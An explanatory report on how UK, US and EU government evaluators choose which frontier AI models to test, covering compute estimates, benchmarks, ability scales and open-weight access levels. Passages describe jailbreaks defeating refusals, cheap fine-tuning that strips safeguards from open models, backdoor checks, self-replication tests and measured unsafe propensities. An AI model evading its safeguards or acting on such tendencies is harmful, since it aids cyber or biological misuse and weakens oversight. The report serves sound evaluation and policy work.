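# How governments choose which frontier AI models to test, and whether open-weight models belong on the list

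## What government evaluators test, and why they must choose

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies build these models to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same skills can help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. Harmful capabilities are abilities that could help cause serious harm of this kind. Since late 2023, governments have run their own tests for these capabilities, some before a model's public release (pre-deployment evaluation) and some after.

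The bodies that run these tests are small, a thorough test takes weeks of skilled work, and developers release more models than the testers can examine. The testers therefore have to choose, usually by estimating how dangerous a model's abilities may be and how easily people can get and use it. These two criteria can lead to different choices, especially for models that anyone can download.

### The evaluators and their powers

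Britain set up the first state body for this work, the AI Safety Institute, at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, but no power to compel anyone. The institute is not a regulator, exchanges information with companies voluntarily and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. Developers nevertheless use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025).

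A year after the launch, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still described itself as a directorate of a government department. Taylor (2026) wrote that month in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that its position was delicate as calls for regulation grew louder.

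The American counterpart is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls "recently renamed". The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026; White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI remains the familiar abbreviation and appears on the evaluations the centre published up to the summer of 2026.

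CAISI cannot compel anyone either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its mandate also includes assessing adversary countries' AI systems, including any hidden backdoors in them, a task that UK AISI's founding paper does not mention. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the approach as "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, also opposes "overly burdensome regulation" but introduces an official label for models that meet a classified threshold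 of cyber capability.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has different legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate those models itself. The Act also lets the Commission fine developers that break its rules. But the office's staff is limited, so it also has to choose which models to test.

### What an evaluation measures

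Cyber tests measure how much of an attack on computer systems a model can carry out. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must get past a security obstacle to find a hidden string of text. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024, used 83 public puzzles for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 private ones that could not have been in any model's training data. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set, but on the university set they could do little beyond some simple reverse engineering. Testers now also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must get through, and they grade difficulty against the skills of working professionals. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time,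 up from about a tenth in early 2024, and that one model had completed tasks that normally require ten years' experience.

Chemical and biological tests start with knowledge. In 2024 UK AISI put more than 600 private questions to five models and compared their answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and take up to an hour over each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Knowing about something doesn't mean being able to make it, so the institute went on to ask models for written laboratory protocols. It scores these out of ten for feasibility, with a score under five meaning that the protocol lacks an essential component, and it has tried out a selection in a real laboratory. The most direct evidence on misuse comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In one of these, non-experts with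 a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the model clearly improved the odds, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Autonomy tests measure how long a model can work unsupervised before it goes wrong. Testers sort the tasks by how long a skilled person would need. In the May 2024 exercise, the two best models finished between 20% and 40% of the tasks that take a person less than an hour, and none of the long ones, which can take up to 20 hours. By mid-2025, the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least an hour. Autonomy tests also include simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers.

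All of these scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because it may reflect poor elicitation. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and use tools. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on one public programming benchmark by almost 40% over the bare model. The AI Security Institute concedes that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do, partly because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further on a chosen task).

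Safeguards are the measures that stop or detect misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get round them. In 2024 UK AISI attacked four models and scored whether they complied with harmful requests and whether they still answered correctly under attack, since an attack that scrambles the answer does less damage. Under attack, every model complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts. Models have since come to differ more in how hard they are to break. UK AISI later found a forty-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, although it had found some way into every system it tested.

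Tests of societal impact focus more on ordinary users than on attackers. In an early test, UK AISI told a model about a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended a career in diplomacy 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. Later work has used randomised trials to measure political persuasion and emotional dependence. CAISI's mandate does not list such studies, so the two institutes might pick different models even if they agreed about everything else.

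### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run and modify the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service or its partners. A model is properly called "open-source" only if the developer has also published the code and the training data or process. UK AISI's glossary draws this distinction, but official documents often use "open-source" for open-weight models too.

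The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and cut off accounts. With an open-weight model, the AI Security Institute notes that users can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply, and that the developer can do little to prevent it. An open-weight model's refusal of harmful requests is therefore weak evidence of what a determined user could get from it, and evaluators learn most from testing its underlying capabilities. The institute also credits open release with benefits, including faster innovation and wider independent scrutiny.

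### The criterion of February 2024

UK AISI published its rule for choosing models early, in barely two paragraphs (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and selected models based on "estimates of the risk of a system possessing harmful capabilities". For these estimates it used proxies such as training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and "expected accessibility", and it intended to develop more rigorous estimates over time. It planned to focus on the most advanced systems and to consider both openly released models and those behind access controls.

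Training compute can plausibly indicate whether a model has a harmful capability. Accessibility affects how many people could use that capability, but not whether the model has it. The institute did not explain how it combined the two. If one model is strong but open only to a few hundred vetted customers, and another is weaker but free to download, the published rule does not determine which to test first.

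The institute also gave no threshold of compute or estimated risk above which it would test a model, and no list of the models it had chosen or turned down. The words "such as" leave room for inputs it did not name. Its definition of advanced AI also includes narrow systems that could cause harm in a single domain, for which total training compute is presumably a worse guide. The institute promised only to "consider" openly released systems, which does not commit it to testing any of them.

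The institute kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. That is a good reason to keep test questions secret, since a developer who had seen them could train a model to pass. The case for hiding the selection rule is weaker, although a developer who knew of a compute cut-off could use slightly less compute to avoid testing. The institute could publish a ranking of its criteria without revealing any test questions. Without that ranking, nobody outside the institute can tell whether it applied its rule consistently, or whether it had anything as definite as a formula.

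By December 2025 the description had changed and no longer mentioned compute. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrates on models that represent the frontier of capability and are most likely to be used in high-stakes applications. It includes open models "where relevant", to help understand the wider ecosystem and how capabilities spread. This gives open models a narrower role than the 2024 text did, though it describes the scope of one publication and may not be the institute's working rule.

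### More models than testers

UK AISI had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations when it published the criterion. By October 2024 it described its staff as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. Ilott and Leung reported that it evaluated 16 models in its first year, or roughly one every three weeks. After two years the total was "more than 30". It is not certain that the two figures count the same thing, but if they do, the pace may have barely risen in the second year.

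This is largely because testing takes time. The test suites took thousands of hours to build, and running them is also slow. The institute normally repeats each task ten times for each model, red-teaming (expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) requires scarce specialists, and an uplift study needs recruits and a control group. Automated question sets are far quicker. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with CAISSI and, according to FedScoop, ran roughly 30 frontier models through it. That is about as many models as UK AISI studied in two years, though this was only one test in one subject. It also gives a rough idea of how many models someone might reasonably call frontier in late 2026.

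UK AISI uses automated sets of this kind as a first pass. It describes them as broad but shallow, and uses the results to direct deeper work. Selection therefore continues after a model has made the list. In the May 2024 exercise, the testers focused on the more capable models for some problems, and they did not give the long autonomy tasks to one model that had completed under a tenth of the short ones.

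HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026. It is hard to guess how many more models this will cover, because the tests keep growing. Evaluators learn nothing from giving a high-school puzzle to a model that can do a professional's work, and more informative tasks take longer to write and run.

The published totals give outsiders little help in checking how governments choose models. UK AISI's May 2024 results covered five models already in public use, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Two years later, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CAISI counts evaluations rather than models and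 may have tested one model several times. Its figure is also a running total, while the British one comes from a single exercise. CAISI does name some of the models it has tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists as an April 2026 evaluation, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. Both are open-weight, but they are also Chinese, so CAISI's duty to assess adversary systems would have led it to test them regardless of how much weight it gives to accessibility.

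## Listing candidate models and estimating their harmful capability

An evaluator can only choose among models it knows about. Developers announce most models, but some exist only on a company's own servers, and others are altered copies that third parties have posted on download sites. The evaluator can't fully test every model on its list, so it has to estimate how dangerous each one is from information that is easier to get.

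### What goes on the list

A developer's strongest model is often one it has not released. UK AISI and CAISI cannot make developers disclose such a model, so they rely on companies with voluntary agreements choosing to tell them. The EU, however, requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or when they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), proposed that developers give notice when they commit the resources for the main training run, well before there is anything to test.

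Developers announce new closed releases, and an evaluator can use them through the developer's service like any other customer. But companies now update their models so often that, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. An evaluator that tests each named release once may miss a large capability gain in an update.

New open-weight releases are the easiest to find and obtain. For its tests of Chinese models in 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers without needing anyone's permission. Evaluators sometimes also get some warning before the weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave evaluators up to eleven days to prepare.

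Modified copies are harder to track because the people who make them have no reason to tell a government. EU guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a developer only if the change is large. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the indicative test as whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes far less compute, so the rule won't cover the copies that matter most for misuse.

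An evaluator can't test every copy of a model, but it can make one and use the result as a guide to the others. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides a method for this. It defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between the released model and the same model without its safeguards. The toolkit estimates those capabilities by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on a set of proxy questions. Suppose a model answers 70% of the proxy questions correctly. If it complies with 5% of dangerous requests, its score is 0.035. If someone removes the safeguards and compliance rises to 95%, the score is 0.665, although its accuracy is still 70%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did not test any copies with the safeguards removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound.

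Narrow models, such as tools that design proteins or genetic sequences, are the easiest to overlook. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "significant generality", so they don't require the makers of these tools to notify anyone. Compute thresholds don't help either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of training compute, and a biology tool could be dangerous at a level that is trivial for a chatbot. Evaluators have to look for these tools in scientific papers and on download sites, or use an index of biological tools, discussed later with the ranking of candidates.

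For general-purpose models, the list also needs a lower limit on capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests including any model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. This limit has the advantage of rising as models improve, but it can't be applied to a model until that model has been released or at least tested.

### Nationality as a ground for selection

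CAISI's 2025 evaluations show a third ground for choosing a model, besides harmful capability and accessibility. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1). It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). DeepSeek's models lagged on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

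The announcement presented the work as a response to America's AI Action Plan (U.S. government, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), which the White House had published in July. Under the plan, CAISI is to study frontier models from China "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results as appropriate. It is also to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and to assess those systems' capabilities and adoption. A separate instruction calls for testing American models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The policy is slightly older than the plan, since the charter for a House Science Committee hearing (2026) dates CAISI's task of evaluating "U.S. and adversary AI systems" to June 2025.

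This purpose shaped what CAISI measured. It compared running costs, counted downloads and scored how often each model repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives. An evaluator needs none of these measures to estimate cyber or biological risk. Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also tested for misuse and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models.

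The case of Kimi K2 Thinking separates nationality from the other grounds for testing more clearly. Moonshot AI released the open-weight model on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month and published the results in December. CAISI called it the most capable model yet from a Chinese developer, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40%, against 49.5% for gpt-oss and 73.5% for GPT-5. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking also had under 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age. An evaluator going by cyber capability and accessibility would have had good reason to put gpt-oss first, yet CAISI included gpt-oss only as a reference model.

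CAISI did have a capability-based reason to test Kimi K2 Thinking, because the model advanced the open-weight frontier overall. But CAISI's later work defines a frontier model as one that surpasses every earlier model from developers in the same country, so a Chinese model can qualify even when several American models are well ahead of it.

### Training compute as a first estimate

Training compute is available earlier than any other signal. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider can often estimate it from two published figures:

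training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because it has a trap in it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small part of the network. The smaller number is the one to use. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the training text at 14.8 trillion tokens, so the sum is:

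6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 operations, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Chip usage provides a second check on the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, a believable rate for the chips it had.

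*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the same total for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, more than eleven times as much. But in DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks and did especially well on maths and code, so an evaluator that ranked the two by compute would have started with the weaker one.

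Distillation is one of several techniques that now make this kind of error more likely. A small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", so some of its ability comes from the compute used to train the teacher. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by staff of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. For current models, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold reduction in compute.

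When one model is trained on another's outputs, the EU also counts the original model's compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). This works when one company makes both models but is less useful when the training is indirect. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers deliberately, and nobody can put a FLOP figure on anything V3 learned from them.

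Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, can add a lot of ability for little compute. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training of this kind, which Epoch AI guesses took less than 10% of the original compute. o1, which also reasons for longer, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. A newer model may even need less total training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 did, although it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. Epoch expected this drop in training compute to be temporary.

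Longer reasoning at run time poses a different problem because it isn't training. A user can get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer on a problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at run time can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. Toby Ord, of Oxford University, found that 100 times more run-time compute produced about the same gain as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. None of the compute-threshold rules that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews attaches any obligation to run-time compute. The person running an open-weight model decides how much of it to use, so no single figure describes what the model can do.

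*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest measurement of how well compute predicts capability. It compares the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but it accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the very best ones. The leading models' compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed all other factors.

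The second result explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best of 2023, but it is less helpful to an evaluator, who usually has to choose among models from the same few months. The compute used to train those models may be fairly close, so their other differences matter a great deal. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, and that the most efficient models (the 90th percentile) got 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient (the 10th), even within a single company. Together, these figures imply that if two models were trained with the same amount of compute and the inefficient one scores 50%, the efficient one could score about 78%. On a test of competition mathematics the spread was 186-fold, so compute seems to be a poorer guide to a specific skill than to general ability, which is worrying for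 anyone who wants to use it to predict skill at hacking.

Developers also rarely publish their models' training compute. Erben and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes compute data as much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Outsiders can therefore estimate compute best for open-weight models, which are the ones they could simply download and test.

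Most of these writers would still keep compute as a first filter. Erben and colleagues call it the best proxy available before deployment and would use it to pick the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends treating it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Any model with high compute would then go on the list, and no model would be left off for low compute alone.

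### Benchmarks, developers' own tests and earlier models

Public benchmark scores are free and often available on the day a model is released. Scores on different benchmarks are also fairly well correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects. So a model that does well at maths and coding is probably good at other things too. But Epoch warns that comparing old models with new ones inflates these figures, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything. The correlation may be much weaker among models released within a few months of each other.

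Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once many score near the top, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, five models scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Four of them were also tested on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and scored between 21% and 57%. GLM-5.2 scored marginally higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but far lower on ExploitBench.

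Developers' own tests can be more detailed, but the developer picks which ones to publish. DeepSeek's published results showed V4 Pro matching American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI (2026) found that it matched one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek does not seem to have misreported anything, since CAISI reproduced its GPQA Diamond result. The gap appeared on benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report, including some whose questions are not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results. Z.ai's report on GLM-5.2 was even less useful for judging danger, because Z.ai published no results for cyber capabilities or safeguards.

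Evaluators can also start from the results of a model's predecessor. If the last version could carry out a type of attack, the new one probably can too. The evaluator then has to guess how much more capable the new model is. A trend reported by the AI Security Institute can help with this. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long an expert would take, has been doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, a model released four months after its predecessor should be able to complete tasks about 1.4 times as long.

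Individual models can differ greatly from the trend. CAISI's 2025 results include both DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528, an update that kept the name. The update more than doubled the score on Cybench, a measure of cyber skill, from 16.7% to 35.5%, and raised it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, from 25.4% to 44.6%. Evaluators would have missed these gains if they had treated the update as too minor to test. A developer's first serious model has no predecessor from which to estimate its capability.

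### A short screening run

When the easily gathered signals disagree, an evaluator can run a small part of its test suite and decide from the result whether to do the rest. UK AISI and CAISI did something close to this with Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model launched and before the planned release of its weights, reports results on ExploitBench and one cyber range. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the agencies to selected tests, but these were enough to place Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the strongest American models.

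A test with only a few attempts can easily miss a harmful capability. On the cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and one success is enough for an attacker who can run the model as often as they like. If its true success rate is one in ten, three attempts would all fail about 73% of the time, and ten would all fail about 35% of the time.

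### Placing models on one scale

CAISI has to compare models that have not all taken the same tests. It borrows a method called item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θ_i and every task *j* has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

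p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. For the overall scale in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. A model doesn't need to have attempted every task, because its results on some tasks show roughly how able it is, and other models' results show how hard the remaining tasks are. CAISI used this method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on one set of cyber challenges after running only part of the set.

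CAISI then rescales the scores so that a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 50% of a set of equally hard tasks has odds of 1. A model 200 points lower has odds of 1/√10, or about 0.316, which gives a success rate of 0.316 / 1.316, or about 24%. A model 400 points below the first would solve about 9%.

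Testing a model on only a few tasks leaves a wide margin of error in the estimate of its ability. Suppose an evaluator already knows how hard its tasks are and gives a model 40 of them, each of which the model has an even chance of solving. The 95% margin is then about 108 points either way. With 400 tasks it shrinks to about 34 points, close to the 28 points that CAISI reports for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The margin is wider if the tasks are much too hard or too easy for the model. If the model can solve only one in twenty of the 40 tasks, the margin grows to roughly 250 points, and the evaluator learns little more than that the model does poorly on them.

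Kimi K3's cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider interval than the other models. Even that interval probably understates the uncertainty, because it covers only chance variation within one benchmark about building exploits. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model is unusually good or bad at other kinds of attack.

The whole method has the same weakness, because it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model with a single dangerous skill will look average if most of the tasks test other skills. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched a more recent American model on that scale than it did overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar way of combining benchmarks, which an evaluator could use to estimate a model's rough position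 from public scores before running its own tests. But the estimate can only reflect the skills that the benchmarks cover.

### Biology and societal harms

Biology benchmarks cover rather little of what matters. The question sets have become too easy for models, which surpassed experts with doctorates on the AI Security Institute's private biology questions in early 2024. A few more points on such a test are weak evidence of whether a novice with the model could make something dangerous. Results on the institute's practical tasks were more uneven. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to complete the design. For instance, they failed to join the sequences in the right order.

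Measures of chemical and biological danger also rank models differently. *FUSE* (2026) scored models separately on how much hazardous knowledge they disclosed, how well they resisted attempts to bypass their refusals, and how harmful the resulting answers were. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, well below the correlation between ordinary benchmarks. An evaluator who picked models by hazardous knowledge would get a noticeably different list from one who picked by harmful answers.

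To test harmful capability directly, experts would grade a model's answers to realistic dangerous requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public benchmark of this kind and warned that publishing one could be a security risk. CAISI has a private set of sensitive biology questions, but it records whether a model complies and in how much detail, not whether the answer is right. Uplift studies are too slow and expensive to help decide which models to test. For now, an evaluator's best guess may be that a model poses about as much biological risk as the last model of similar general ability, which is a weak basis for leaving any model off the list.

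Societal harms are even harder to predict from capability, since they depend on how a model behaves with ordinary users. Capability is a poor guide even to unsafe behaviour in general. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested models' inclination to act unsafely and found it largely unrelated to their position on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked highly, but Gemini had one of the strongest unsafe tendencies, while Claude's was much weaker than that of most other models.

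Behaviour can also change with the setting. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political bias, the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Evaluators could at least have guessed from the developer's nationality that they should look for this, but not from compute or a maths score. For emotional dependence or persuasion, the most useful thing to know in advance is probably how many people will use the model, and for what. More than a third of people in Britain have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to the AI Security Institute, so a popular model of middling ability could do more of this kind of harm than a stronger one that few people use.

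## Judging how accessibility changes the risk

The number of people who can use a model matters for attacks as well as for emotional dependence, because a wider audience is more likely to include someone who wants to do harm. An evaluator also needs to know whether the developer can spot and stop that person, and whether it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, part of a 2024 report on open models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration describes openness as a spectrum. Developers can give different people different kinds of access, or widen access in stages so that problems show up early. Six levels cover most cases, from the most closed to the most open:

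| Level of access | Who could misuse the model | Safeguards that still work | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Employees, or an intruder | Staff vetting, security and logs | Yes |
| A few trusted partners | Partners' employees, or someone using their accounts | Contracts and monitoring, plus any filters the developer leaves on | Yes |
| Vetted customers | Anyone who passes the checks | Identity checks, filters, monitoring and bans | Yes |
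| Public service with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans | Yes |
| Hosted open model | Anyone with an account at any host | Refusals, plus whatever each host adds | Only from its own service, once the weights are out |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Refusals, until someone removes them | No |

Closely related models can have different levels of access. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to all users but restricted Mythos 5 to the partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) explained that Fable was a limited version of Mythos, which Anthropic held back because of cybersecurity fears.

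Days later, the US government showed how quickly an order can end access to a closed model, which would not have been possible if people had already downloaded it. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a way round the safeguards, which made the White House worry about China's access, according to the risk analysts at RANE (2026). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

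A hosted open model is harder to classify. The host can see what people ask and close their accounts, but it may choose not to, and once the weights are public, a banned user can switch to another host. Kimi K3's safeguards, for example, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when UK AISI and CAISI tested it as a hosted service. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues suggest in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that developers could arrange some monitoring with hosts. That would help only if most hosts agreed.

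A developer can move a closed model up and down these levels but cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. An evaluator can therefore rate a closed model by its present access and revise the rating later. If a developer has announced a date for publishing a model's weights, it makes more sense to rate the model as if people could already download it.

### What open release changes

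Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own machines, on rented servers or through a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer sees none of this use by default, so it can't monitor users or ban them. Developers can attach conditions to the download. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, for example, refers to the "restrictive license" that Moonshot attached to Kimi K3. But licence terms are unlikely to deter a criminal, and NTIA notes that they can be hard to enforce.

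Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove from open models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attempts and reports that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undid the protection. Removing the refusals takes some skill and hardware, but only one person has to do it, since they can then share the altered copy. Some open models don't need altering. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, refused none of the cyber tasks in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

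A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Being unable to recall a model matters more because its usable ability can grow after release, as people build better scaffolds for it. The developer of a closed model can respond by tightening the safeguards, but for an open model the only response left is to strengthen the defences of likely targets.

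The main practical limit on misuse is hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists its weights as 4-bit numbers. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 data-centre chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least ten. Like DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts for each token, but all of them have to be held in memory.

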